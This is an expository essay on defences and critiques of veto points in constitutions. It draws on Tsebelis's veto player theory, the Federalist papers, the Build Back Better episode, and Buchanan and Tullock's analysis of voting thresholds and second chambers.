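# Defenses of Veto Points as Protection Against Error, Haste and Tyranny

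## What veto points are and what they are said to prevent

A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which someone can stop a proposal. Governments differ in how many they have. In the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate or the president can stop a bill, and judges can strike it down after it becomes law. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer obstacles. People have disagreed about how many veto points a constitution should have since at least the drafting of the American one.

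Defenders make four claims for veto points. A proposal that several bodies must approve is less likely to contain a serious error, because each body may notice what the others missed. The extra stages also give anger time to cool and information time to arrive. A single ruler or majority cannot easily turn the state against everyone else when others can refuse. And a lobby has to win over more people to get a favour, which slows capture, the use of public power for an organized private interest at the public's expense. Critics reply that the same stages block needed reforms until the government can no longer act well, a condition Francis Fukuyama calls vetocracy.

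Defenders of veto points worry about wrongful approval, which means letting a harmful proposal through, while critics worry about wrongful rejection, which means stopping a beneficial one. If the proposals themselves stay the same, adding a veto point can reduce wrongful approvals but never increase them, and can increase wrongful rejections but never reduce them. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the proposals are and how well the people with the veto can tell harmful proposals from beneficial ones.

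### The path of a bill

A bill in the US Congress usually goes to a committee first, and many go no further. President Clinton's health plan failed at that stage in the 1990s. According to the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan's backers abandoned it. A bill that gets through committee needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote, because of a practice known as the filibuster, so 41 senators can block one. A rule that requires more than a simple majority is called a supermajority rule.

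Both chambers of Congress must pass the same text. The president then signs the bill or returns it with objections, which Congress can override only with two-thirds of each house. Miller (2017) explains in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* that an unsigned bill also fails if Congress has adjourned by the end of the ten days the president has to decide. Judges can then strike down a law they find unconstitutional, and legislators who know this write their laws with the judges in mind. Tsebelis reports that when power shifted between left and right in France, parliamentary majorities ended up copying the Constitutional Court's wording into their laws.

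A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo, which is the state of affairs that continues if nobody makes a new decision. Veto points and veto players are easy to confuse because they mostly coincide in the American case. But if American parties were perfectly disciplined and one of them held the House, the Senate and the presidency, a bill would still pass through three stages, with a single player deciding at all of them. Because American parties are less disciplined than that, Tsebelis counts three players, and the distance between their positions varies with the elections.

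In a parliamentary system the majority in parliament chooses the cabinet, so an executive veto is rarely an issue. Greece has one chamber, and a single party with a majority there can change the law alone. Where no party has a majority, each party whose votes the coalition needs becomes a veto player. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) calls these partisan veto players, as distinct from the institutional veto players named in a constitution. Germany has two or three veto players, depending on whether the opposition controls the upper house, and Britain has one. The House of Lords can only delay most bills, but Tsebelis mentions some that it held up until an election came and the government dropped them. In such cases the Lords act as a veto point even though they are not a veto player.

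Politicians who meet a veto also look for a bypass, a route to the same goal that avoids the veto point. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing French government, the majority passed the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

What a veto protects depends on the default rule, which determines what happens if nobody decides. Usually nothing changes. If last year's budget carries over when parliament fails to pass a new one, blocking the budget keeps last year's spending in place. But if a law has an expiry date, blocking its renewal ends the programme. Private activities commonly fall under one of two defaults. Either people may do something until the state forbids it, or they may not do it until the state approves. The first generally applies to a new kitchen gadget and the second to a new medicine. The regulator's permission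 for the medicine is an approval gate, meaning a veto point placed before a private activity. Both defaults contain a status-quo bias, which here means the advantage that decision rules give to leaving things as they are. This bias favours the gadget's seller, but it keeps the medicine off the shelves until it is approved.

### Three players on a line

In Tsebelis's theory, three things make policy hard to change: many veto players, large differences between them, and agreement within each of them. He measures how far a political system can move by its winset, the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

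In a simple example, a programme costs $20 billion a year and the only question is how much to spend on it. Each player has a favourite figure and prefers whatever lies closer to it. The House wants $60 billion, the Senate $50 billion and the president $35 billion. Each chamber's favourite is that of its middle member, because under majority rule the version that member prefers wins any vote between two. The House's favourite is $40 billion above current spending, so the House gains from any figure less than $40 billion from its favourite, or between $20 billion and $100 billion. Similarly, the Senate gains from any figure between $20 billion and $80 billion, and the president from any figure between $20 billion and $50 billion. A change needs the agreement of all three, so only a figure between $20 billion and $50 billion can pass.

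| Whose agreement a change needs (favourite figure) | Figures that all of them prefer to 20 |
|---|---|
| House (60) | 20 to 100 |
| House (60), Senate (50) | 20 to 80 |
| House (60), Senate (50), president (35) | 20 to 50 |
| House (60), president (35) | 20 to 50 |
| House (60), Senate (50), president (25) | 20 to 30 |
| House (60), Senate (50), president (15) | none |

The set shrinks as players join and as the president's preferred level of spending moves further from the others'. It is empty in the last row because the president wants to cut spending and the other two want to raise it. For the same reason, the players cannot agree to change any level of spending between the lowest and highest they prefer.

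Removing the Senate changes nothing, as the fourth row shows. A player prefers a new figure to 20 exactly when the player's favourite is closer to the new figure than to 20. If this is true of both the president and the House, it is also true of anyone whose favourite lies between theirs. Tsebelis says that the player in the middle is absorbed, and he proves the same result for policies with any number of dimensions. A second chamber whose majority sits between the first chamber and the president adds a stage to the process but does not restrain the outcome. Tsebelis finds an early form of this idea in James Madison, who expected two chambers to protect against "sinister combinations" in proportion to how much they differed.

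A player outside the range still matters, though sometimes for decisions other than the current one. If a fourth player wanted 90, the range would still be 20 to 50, because the president would still set its upper end. But if the programme had cost 75, the first three players would have agreed on a cut and the fourth would have blocked it.

The 60-vote threshold can also narrow the range. If senators are ranked from the keenest spender to the least keen and the sixtieth wants 30, that senator gains only from figures between 20 and 40. The Senate, which the other two had absorbed at 50, now sets the limit, and the range falls from 20–50 to 20–40. Tsebelis uses this to explain a finding that seems to conflict with his theory. David Mayhew found in 1991 that about as many significant American laws passed under divided government as when one party held the presidency and both chambers. If most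 important bills need votes from the minority party in the Senate anyway, unified government doesn't fully remove the other party's veto.

Within the range, the outcome depends on who makes the proposal. If the House can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for just under 50. A president with the same power would ask for 35 and get it. The smaller the range, the less this advantage matters.

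*Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003), a critical review of this literature, points out that the model assumes players accept any gain, however small, and cannot trade favours across issues. If they could trade, many players with different priorities might agree quite easily. But an opposition party may refuse a bill it mildly likes, because voters will credit the government. Ganghof expresses this as a ratio, the largest distance from its preferred policy that a party will accept divided by the distance between that policy and the status quo. In the model the ratio is one. If the president's ratio were 0.6, the upper limit in the example would be 44 instead of 50.

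### What happened when researchers counted laws

Tsebelis ran the first large test himself in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose veto players held positions further apart produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer, or that differed more from their predecessors, produced more.

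The effect is small and rests on few cases. On Ganghof's reading, the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. He also finds that the relationship loses statistical significance without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which held office for unusually long. He doubts that the test could have refuted the theory, because it places parties on a general left–right scale that may reveal little about what they wanted in labour law.

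A later and much larger study, *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017), coded about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Across all governments taken together, the distance between coalition parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, which lose their majority if any one party leaves, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as that distance went from its smallest to its largest value. Tsebelis counts every party in government as a veto player, but a surplus party can object without being able to stop anything, so this result fits the logic of the theory better than it fits his way of counting. Recessions raised the number of reforms by roughly a fifth to a quarter, so whether a government acts depends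 only partly on its capacity to act.

These studies concern coalition parties and provide little evidence about second chambers, presidents or courts. The evidence on institutions is more anecdotal. In practice, European governments decided by unanimity until 1987, when the Single European Act took effect and brought majority voting into use. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was ready within five years. Tsebelis attributes this to the change from many veto players to one. But the governments that gave up their vetoes also wanted the single market, so we can't tell from this case how much the voting rule mattered. While unanimity held up legislation, the European Court of Justice advanced integration through its rulings, and its role declined once the governments could legislate again.

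### When lawmakers expect the veto

The discussion so far has taken the proposals as given and covered only which of them survive, but legislators who know that a veto is coming will propose something else. In the example, if Congress ignored the president and sent a bill for 60, he would veto it and spending would stay at 20, although all three players prefer 45 to 20. Miller shows that a legislature with foresight avoids this by trimming the bill to what the president will barely accept. It passes fewer doomed bills and changes the status quo more often, and the president shapes the result without vetoing anything. In practice, neither side knows the other's limit exactly, which is one reason real vetoes occur.

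*How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo*, an essay in the online law and politics magazine Law & Liberty, argues that judicial review does not necessarily reduce the number of laws. The usual reasoning is that if a legislature passes N laws and a court strikes down n of them, N − n remain, which cannot exceed N. But N may itself depend on the court. The essay compares judicial review to car insurance. Insured drivers drive more and take less care, and legislators who expect judges to catch the worst results may likewise pass more laws and draft them less carefully. If they would pass 100 laws without a court and 120 with one, and the judges strike down 10, then 110 laws remain. The outcome depends on how strongly legislators respond, so the essay calls the effect on the number of laws indeterminate.

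A second chamber can raise the number of laws passed more directly, because it can start bills as well as stop them. The companion essay, Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points*, looks at the four American states that switched between one chamber and two. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average with two chambers, though in Georgia the difference was not statistically significant. Nebraska, which switched from two chambers to one in the 1930s, passed more with one. Four cases spread over 150 years are weak evidence, and the essay treats them as illustrative at best.

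In Western Europe, where the comparison is firmer, Tsebelis finds that countries with many veto players pass fewer significant laws but more laws overall, most of them minor. A high count of laws is therefore compatible with a small winset, and the essays' argument weakens his theory less than it first seems to. It is a bigger problem for the claim that veto points reduce error. If legislators grow careless because they expect a court to catch their mistakes, having the court makes the country safer only if the judges catch more mistakes than their presence encourages.

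## The Madisonian case: haste, faction and concentrated power

The classic defence of veto points came from men who had seen legislatures act with little to stop them. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays, now called *The Federalist*, to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed Constitution. Most defenders of veto points still start with *The Federalist*, although the essays are campaign writing and the three men sometimes defended provisions they disliked.

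### The state legislatures of the 1780s

After independence, most states gave their legislatures more power than their governors and courts, and in most of them voters elected representatives every year. In April 1787 Madison listed his complaints in *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He thought the states passed too many laws and repealed them before anyone had tested their merits or people in remote districts had heard of them. He was most alarmed that unjust majorities in the state legislatures were violating individual rights.

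Many of the disputes were about debt. Farmers owed taxes and private debts that they could not pay, and several legislatures helped them by printing paper money or postponing repayment. Rhode Island went furthest, issuing paper money in 1786 and penalizing creditors who refused to take it at face value. In Madison's view, debtors were using their numbers to take creditors' property. The historian Woody Holton (2007), in *Unruly Americans and the Origins of the Constitution*, is more sympathetic to the debtors and argues that they were seeking relief from heavy taxes that went largely to speculators in government bonds. If Holton is right, some of the majorities Madison considered oppressive had a fair grievance, and a check strong enough to stop oppressive majorities would have stopped them too.

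Madison, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), defined a faction as a group, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest sets it against other citizens' rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought the causes of faction were permanent, because people reason imperfectly and own unequal amounts of property. He argued that legislators who vote on debts, tariffs or taxes are judges in their own case. A minority faction can be outvoted, but a majority faction cannot, and Madison's remedy was a large republic. It contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share an unjust aim. If a majority does share one, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together.

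This remedy needs no veto point, since a single chamber representing a large country would get the same benefit. Madison connects size to veto points in a later essay, *The Federalist 63* (1788), where he admits that size has a drawback. People spread over a wide territory are slower to catch a violent passion, but they may also stay longer under the influence of false reports from interested men. He therefore wanted other precautions as well.

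### Delay, a different kind of chamber, and self-defence

Defenders who cite Madison often run three of these precautions together, though each works in its own way and fails under different conditions.

Madison expected the people sometimes to demand, in a moment of passion, measures that they would later be the first to regret. A senate could delay such a measure until they had thought again. He believed that this would have kept the Athenians from voting the same citizens "the hemlock on one day, and statues on the next". He also expected the public's settled opinion to win in the end, so his argument supports postponing decisions, not blocking them permanently. Delay works only if the passion fades before the measure can pass and if waiting does little harm. It does not help in a lasting conflict of interest, such as one over debt relief, because debtors will still want relief after the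 delay.

A second chamber can also stop lasting factions if its members are chosen differently from those of the first and have a different outlook. Madison argues in *The Federalist 62* (1788) that schemers must then win over two bodies instead of one, and that the less alike the two are, the less likely they are to conspire together. The proposed Senate was smaller than the House, and its members had to be at least 30 years old instead of 25. State legislatures would choose senators for six years, while voters would elect representatives for two. Madison also expected senators to know more than representatives. He blamed many bad state laws on the ignorance of legislators, most of whom came from private occupations, served briefly and had little reason to study legislation.

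Having two chambers was not enough. In 1787 every state except Pennsylvania and Georgia had two, and Rhode Island's upper house, which voters elected annually, went along with the paper-money laws. Madison preferred to cite Maryland, whose senate, chosen by electors for five-year terms, rejected paper-money bills that the lower house had passed. Two states are weak evidence, but they fit his argument. The Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 later removed one of the differences between chambers that he relied on by having voters elect senators directly.

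The self-defence argument for veto points is that they stop one branch from taking over another's powers, whether or not they improve the laws. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison proposes to give officials both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist encroachment: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He thought the legislature should be divided because it was the strongest branch of a republic, and that the executive was weak and needed strengthening. Hamilton, in *The Federalist 73* (1788), calls self-defence the main purpose of the president's veto, since without it Congress could strip the president of his powers bit by bit or abolish them in a single vote. Such a veto can protect the president for years without being used.

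Self-defence depends on officials who care more about their office than about their party. Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar at Berkeley, thinks party loyalty is now usually stronger. In *The Forgotten Safeguard* (2025), he concludes that Madison's safeguards tend to disappear once one party controls several institutions. The three stages then have a single veto player. Bills also face less delay, because party leaders who agree can hurry them through in a few days.

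### A few good laws for many bad ones

Hamilton answered the objection that a president who can stop bad laws can also stop good ones. He argued that preventing a number of bad laws would amply make up for the harm from "defeating a few good laws." His argument assumes only that Congress sometimes errs through haste, inattention or bad intent, and that people in different positions are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. It therefore applies even if the president is no wiser than Congress.

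Whether vetoes do more good than harm depends on the size of the blocked laws' effects as well as the number of good and bad laws blocked. Suppose vetoes stop seven harmful bills and three beneficial ones. If each harmful law would have cost the country $1 billion and each beneficial one would have been worth $2 billion, the vetoes save $7 billion and lose $6 billion. If each beneficial law would have been worth $3 billion, the vetoes leave the country $2 billion worse off.

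Hamilton was also confident because he and Madison thought that changing the law was costly in itself, even when the new law was good. If each change costs people $0.3 billion in adjustment, blocking ten bills saves another $3 billion and turns the loss in the case above into a gain of $1 billion.

Madison lists several costs of frequently changing the law. People cannot obey a law if they cannot guess what it will be tomorrow. A merchant will not risk his fortune in a new trade that may become unlawful before he has started. Foreign governments stop trusting the country. Rich and well-informed people profit from each new rule because they can see its consequences before farmers and labourers do. Critics of veto points seldom credit Madison with this last argument, which defends stability on behalf of the poor.

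Both men assumed that their legislatures made too many laws. They were describing the America of the 1780s, and the trade-off looks worse wherever the main problem is a failure to act. Even where there are too many laws, veto points may be only a partial cure, since the West European countries with many veto players passed fewer significant laws but more laws overall. Hamilton's reasoning also applies better to new laws than to old ones, because repealing a harmful law takes a bill too, and the president can veto it.

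### The limits Hamilton and Madison set

Neither man wanted a minority to be able to stop ordinary business, as they had seen happen under the Articles of Confederation, which joined the states before the Constitution. The most important resolutions needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states. In *The Federalist 22* (1787), Hamilton calls a rule of this kind a "poison" that looks like a remedy. When a few delegations stayed away, Delaware and Rhode Island, with about a sixtieth of the population, could halt Congress, just as a single deputy could halt the Polish parliament.

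His argument begins with emergencies, when the government has to act. If the majority needs the minority's consent, the minority can dictate terms. Sometimes the two sides cannot agree and a necessary measure fails. A supermajority rule also makes bribery cheaper. Hamilton imagines a country at war that needs peace while its ally wants to fight on. If making peace takes two-thirds of the votes, the ally has to buy only a little over a third of them, compared with about half under simple majority rule.

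In *The Federalist 58* (1788), Madison grants that requiring more than a majority might protect some interests and slow hasty measures. He still rejects the idea for ordinary laws because "the power would be transferred to the minority", which could then escape fair sacrifices or extort favours in a crisis. The Constitution reserves two-thirds votes for special matters such as treaties, removal from office after impeachment, and constitutional amendments, and it sets no 60-vote rule for ordinary Senate bills. Supporters of the filibuster can cite Madison on the value of delay, but they also have to answer his objection that a minority could use its veto to extort favours.

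Hamilton and Madison did accept a rule that bills must pass two chambers, each by a majority. In practice this differs less from a minority veto than they suggested. Hamilton had calculated that seven of the thirteen states, a majority, held less than a third of the people. He objected to giving every state an equal vote, but the Constitution kept the equal vote in the Senate. Madison called this a compromise and the lesser evil rather than justifying it by theory, and he conceded that the extra check might sometimes do harm. He counted on the House's control over money to protect the larger states.

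### Absolute, overridable and delaying vetoes

The Federalists also considered how strong the president's veto should be. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be safe or sufficient, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. Hamilton pointed out that British monarchs had long since stopped refusing bills (the last refusal was in 1708) and instead used their influence to kill unwelcome ones earlier. He expected a president to use an overridable veto more readily than an absolute one, because it would succeed only if more than a third of one chamber agreed with him, so the weaker power might restrain Congress more.

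| Veto | Example | How supporters of a bill can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | House and Senate over each other's bills | Persuade or replace the members who object |
| Overridable | US president | Win two-thirds of both chambers |
| Delaying | House of Lords, over most bills | Pass the bill again in the Commons in a later session |

An overridable veto tests the size of a majority, while a delaying veto tests how long it lasts. The delaying veto is the better protection against haste, since frightened legislators often agree with one another. In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, 98 of 100 senators voted for the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. A president who opposed the act could not have stopped it with a veto, but a compulsory wait of a year would have given senators time to read it. An overridable veto can also let the same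 president defeat a steady 60% majority year after year. Congress has overridden only about one in fourteen vetoes in which the president returned the bill with objections, so most vetoed bills die, at least until the next election.

The British arrangement is the closest to what Madison described. The Parliament Act of 1911 replaced the Lords' absolute veto over most bills with a power to delay them for about two years, which a second act cut to about one year in 1949. The Lords can delay bills that deal only with taxes or spending for no more than a month. Between 1911 and 2004 the Commons used the procedure to pass seven acts without the Lords' consent, so the Lords could make the Commons decide twice but could not overrule it.

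A delay does not always calm people. The Lords held up the Irish home rule bill from 1913 to 1914, and meanwhile both its opponents and its supporters in Ireland formed armed militias. Nobody knows whether passing it sooner would have gone better. The Lords' power to delay is stronger shortly before an election, when a delay can defeat a bill.

A delaying veto is also weak protection for the body that holds it. The Commons used the 1911 act to override the Lords' objection and pass the 1949 act, which limited the Lords' veto further. The 1911 act did keep the Lords' absolute veto over bills to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. This exception makes sense in Madison's terms. A delay is enough to guard against haste in most laws, but it is useless against a majority that wants to stay in power without an election, because the majority can wait until the delay ends.

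### The modern heirs

The law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport have built the most general modern version of the argument. In his Law & Liberty essay *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution*, Rappaport describes the Constitution as made up mostly of supermajority rules. Some are explicit, such as the two-thirds vote for treaties. He includes individual rights because removing them takes an amendment, which normally needs two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. He also includes ordinary lawmaking because needing approval from both chambers and the president works like a mild supermajority rule, a point he takes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In the second part of the essay, he explains that the Framers chose such rules because they wanted the English limits on popular power without a king or hereditary nobles. They therefore replaced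 the king's absolute veto with one that two-thirds of Congress could override.

The account fits treaties and amendments well but ordinary laws less well. Two chambers and a president require more than a simple majority only insofar as they differ. When one party's voters elect all of them, a narrow majority of the country can be enough to pass a law.

Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia made the argument bluntly to the Senate Judiciary Committee in October 2011. He said that many dictatorships had fine bills of rights on paper, and that Americans owed their freedom to the structure of their government. He said they should learn to love gridlock, because the complicated process made it easy for a threatened minority to stop a bill. He considered two equally powerful chambers a rarity and wrongly dismissed the Italian senate as honorific. Both Italian chambers must pass every law, and a government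 needs the confidence of each.

Yuval Levin, a political analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, values veto points for a different reason. In *American Covenant* (2024) he argues that the Constitution is meant to unify a divided people by making opponents bargain. By unity he means acting together without necessarily thinking alike. When a bill fails because no one tried to win over the other side, Scalia would count that as a success, but Levin would be disappointed. Levin blames the lack of bargaining on narrow majorities that hope to govern alone after the next election, and on party leaders who have taken over work that committees used to do.

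Maurer asks how much obstruction is desirable. Parties need enthusiastic supporters to turn out, he argues, so they promise more than the median voter wants, and policy swings one way and then the other. Voters can correct this only if the winners enact enough for people to judge the results. If the rules make change too gradual, voters may take several elections to notice they dislike it. If the rules are too loose, policy goes further than voters need to judge it and needlessly enrages the losing side. Ideally, bills that both parties support would face little resistance, and bills further from agreement would face more. Maurer believes the internal rules of Congress have evolved to do roughly this. Even failed obstruction limits how far policy can swing, because delaying a bill uses up time the majority needs for the rest of its programme.

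McGinnis goes further, arguing in Law & Liberty's *Defending the Consensus Constitution* that major national change should wait for broad agreement while states try different policies and learn from one another. He expects this to reduce polarization too, since people fear their opponents less when a bare majority cannot remake the country. But American polarization grew for decades under a system that already needed broad agreement to pass most major bills, so the requirement is not enough to prevent it.

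### Build Back Better

McGinnis wrote that essay about Build Back Better, President Biden's plan to spend roughly $2 trillion over ten years on child care, preschool, health insurance, clean energy and other programs. The House passed the bill in November 2021. Democrats were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that exempts certain budget bills from the filibuster, so they needed only a simple majority in the Senate. They held 50 of the 100 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. In December Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, announced that he would vote no, citing inflation and the national debt among his reasons.

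The following August, Congress passed a much smaller law, the Inflation Reduction Act. It provided about $370 billion for energy and climate programmes, allowed Medicare to negotiate some drug prices and set a minimum tax for large corporations. It left out the plans for child care and preschool. No Republican in either chamber voted for it, and the vice president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate.

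McGinnis had no doubt that the resistance to the larger bill was healthy. Biden's party had lost 13 House seats in the election he won, and McGinnis thought that voters had chosen him for his temperament and his handling of the pandemic, not to transform the country. He also saw the bill's tax relief for people with high state and local taxes as proof that a narrow majority must make concessions to win its last few votes. The relief would have gone largely to the wealthy, whom most Democrats had campaigned to tax more, and the 2022 law left it out. Defenders of veto points can add that inflation had reached 9.1% by June 2022, which made a smaller bill look prudent.

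According to McGinnis, the law professor Richard Pildes takes the opposing view that when one party controls the whole government and still cannot pass its programme, citizens may conclude that democracy does not work. Critics can also point out that blocking the bill did not keep things as they were for families who received the expanded child tax credit, which ran out at the end of 2021 and which the bill would have renewed. The share of children in poverty on the Census Bureau's broader measure rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, though the end of other pandemic aid also contributed.

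The result is hard to attribute to consensus, since the 2022 law passed without any Republican votes. One member's vote in an evenly divided Senate stopped the larger bill, which might well have passed with two more Democratic senators. The case supports the argument for delay, however, because eight more months of bargaining produced a cheaper law that the last holdout could accept.

The case also complicates McGinnis's argument about holdouts. He expects that the more votes a bill needs, the more legislators will demand something for their districts, until the bill becomes too expensive for its sponsors. But a legislator's bargaining power depends on how many others could take their place. If a bill needs 60 votes and appeals to 75 senators, no one is indispensable, but if it needs 50 votes and appeals to exactly 50, any one of them can block it. Raising the threshold weakens holdouts only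 if sponsors respond by writing bills that more legislators want.

The hurdles also did not produce the stability Madison wanted. In July 2025 Republicans used the same budget procedure, and another vice president's tie-breaking vote, to end or shorten many of the clean-energy tax credits in the 2022 law. They also raised the limit on deductions for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000, after several of their members from high-tax states held out for it. Companies that had planned investments around the energy credits were in the position of Madison's merchant.

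## The public-choice case: the costs of losing a vote

Hamilton and Madison reasoned from legislatures they had observed. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to use self-interest alone to justify voting rules that require broad agreement. They ask which rules people would choose for their country if they did not know which side of its later votes they would be on. The book helped found public choice, the field that applies economic reasoning to politics.

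Most of the book is about the share of voters who must agree before a group can act. Buchanan and Tullock say in the preface that they do not directly discuss the division of powers or the executive veto. Their argument still bears on veto points because, as Rappaport noted, these can work like a mild supermajority rule.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The central chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, starts with people who expect to live under the rules for a long time. They will win some votes and lose others, and they cannot predict which. They gain nothing by tilting the rules toward farmers or creditors, because they may end up on the other side. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players who discuss the rules of a game before they play.

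Such people expect two kinds of cost from collective decisions. External cost is the loss from decisions made against their wishes, and decision cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision.

External cost is highest when any one person can commit the whole group. Suppose any resident of a town can order repairs to his own street, paid for by a town property tax. Each resident gets the benefit of his own repairs but pays only a small part of the bill, so the town repairs far too much. The more residents who have to agree, the fewer decisions go against any given taxpayer. Under unanimity the expected external cost is zero, because anyone can block a decision that would harm him.

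Decision cost rises as more people have to agree, slowly at first and then steeply. As with Build Back Better, a holdout's power depends on whether anyone else could take his place. Somebody usually can under simple majority rule, but nobody can under unanimity, so everyone has a reason to demand most of the gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. The applicant needs the consent of 80% of them, which is much easier to get than the consent of all because one stubborn neighbour can't block the exception.

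Defenders of veto points often overlook that Buchanan and Tullock's decision cost includes the value of agreements that people never reach. Wrongful rejection therefore already counts against high thresholds in their analysis.

### Finding the best threshold

The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. In a simple illustration that is not from the book, k is the share of votes that a decision needs, external cost is a(1 − k)², and decision cost is bk². As k rises, external cost falls, reaching zero at unanimity, and decision cost rises. The sum is smallest where a slightly higher threshold reduces external cost by as much as it increases decision cost. This happens when 2a(1 − k) = 2bk, so the best share is k = a/(a + b).

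If a = 100 and b = 25, the best share is 0.8. If bargaining is four times as costly, so that b = 100, the best share is 0.5.

| Share of votes required | External cost | Total cost when b = 25 | Total cost when b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| 2/3 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| 4/5 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 68.0 |
| All | 0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |

When bargaining costs are low, even unanimity does better than simple majority, but when they are high, the four-fifths rule costs about a third more than simple majority. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b. In this example it is 60% if a is one and a half times b, and two-thirds if a is twice b. A defender of high thresholds therefore has to show that the damage from bad laws is large compared with the cost of bargaining, including the good laws that bargaining fails to produce. The curves here are gentler than the ones Buchanan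 and Tullock had in mind. They expected decision cost to rise sharply near unanimity, which would make the very highest thresholds look worse.

The ratio differs from one subject to another, so Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a constitution should contain several thresholds. People stand to lose most where the state can redefine or take away their property and personal rights, so they would want something close to unanimity there. They would accept a lower threshold for schools, policing or mosquito control. Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about 51%, and think that anyone who does should show that one of the two costs changes abruptly at the halfway point. There is a fairly good reason to think that decision cost does, because if 40% of the votes were enough, one group could pass a law and another could repeal it the same day. Simple majority is therefore probably the lowest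 workable rule, even where the formula gives a share below a half.

High voting thresholds need not mean a small government, because people who can block harmful decisions may be willing to hand more tasks to the state. Buchanan and Tullock credit the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell with seeing that a programme too unpopular to win a majority under ordinary taxes might pass almost unanimously if its sponsors had to fit the taxes to the people who benefit.

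The argument assumes that people cannot predict which side of future votes they will be on. Its authors think it has little relevance for a society split into lasting racial, religious or class blocs, one of which holds the advantage when the rules are written. But minorities most need protection in those societies, so the defence of minority vetoes needs a different argument.

### Trading votes on a hundred farms

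In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock use a township of 100 farmers to show where external costs come from under majority rule. Four or five farmers depend on each local road, and everyone pays for repairs through a common tax. If the farmers vote on each road separately and consider only their own benefit, about 95 vote against each repair and all the roads decay. They therefore trade votes, a practice known in American politics as logrolling.

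Suppose 51 of a township's 100 farmers agree to support repairs to one another's roads. If all 100 pay equal taxes, the 51 pay 51 cents of every dollar the township spends. They gain from any repair worth more to them than 51 cents per dollar spent, and the other 49 pay for work that does nothing for them. If a repair needed 80 votes, the coalition would pay 80 cents of each dollar and would have less reason to approve wasteful work. External cost therefore falls as the threshold rises.

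The coalition of 51 is unlikely to last. The 49 can offer two of its members excellent roads in return for changing sides, and the new majority is just as fragile. Buchanan and Tullock expect the farmers to end up with many overlapping bargains that get nearly every road repaired. Each farmer also pays for bargains he took no part in, so the township maintains its roads to a higher standard than the farmers think worth the money. But anyone who refuses on principle to trade votes pays the same taxes and keeps a bad road. The political scientist Anthony McGann sees the instability of majorities as a point in favour of majority rule, because today's losers can break up the majority and join the next one.

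Buchanan and Tullock do not want to ban vote trading, because without it a majority that hardly cares can override a minority that cares a great deal. They suggest that a national referendum might well deny Southern Democrats free radio time, but that such a measure would have no chance in Congress, because the minority's supporters would offer votes on other bills to stop it. Trading gives an intense minority something like a veto, but it also lets that minority make other people pay for its roads.

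### What a second chamber adds

Tullock did most of the work on *The Bicameral Legislature*, the chapter closest to the usual debate about veto points. It describes 39,601 voters arranged in a square of 199 columns and 199 rows. Each column elects one member of the first chamber. To control that chamber, a coalition needs 100 of the 199 members, each elected by 100 of the 199 voters in their column. So 10,000 voters, about a quarter of the total, can pass a bill that serves only themselves.

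If each row also elects one member of a second chamber, the same 10,000 voters could still control both chambers by forming a block of 100 rows by 100 columns. Tullock doubts that such a block would hold together. If one voter demands more, the others can get rid of him only by dropping his entire row or column, and 99 other voters with it. Everyone in the block has the same reason to hold out.

It is easier to replace him with two voters, one who helps carry his row and another who helps carry his column. If sponsors have to pay about the same for each vote in each chamber, they have no reason to seek out voters who count in both, and the groups that carry the two chambers will overlap only by chance. The two groups of 10,000 will then share about 2,500 voters, for a total of about 17,500. Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012), in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, write the same sum in fractions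 of the electorate, as 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. A single chamber would need a seven-eighths majority to require as many voters.

A seven-eighths rule would make every bill hard to pass, whereas a second chamber mostly hinders bills that an intense minority wants at other people's expense. On matters such as the criminal code, where the two sides may care equally, a majority of voters will usually have a majority in both chambers. If this is right, a second chamber offers protection while adding less than a high threshold would to the time and effort of passing bills that most people want.

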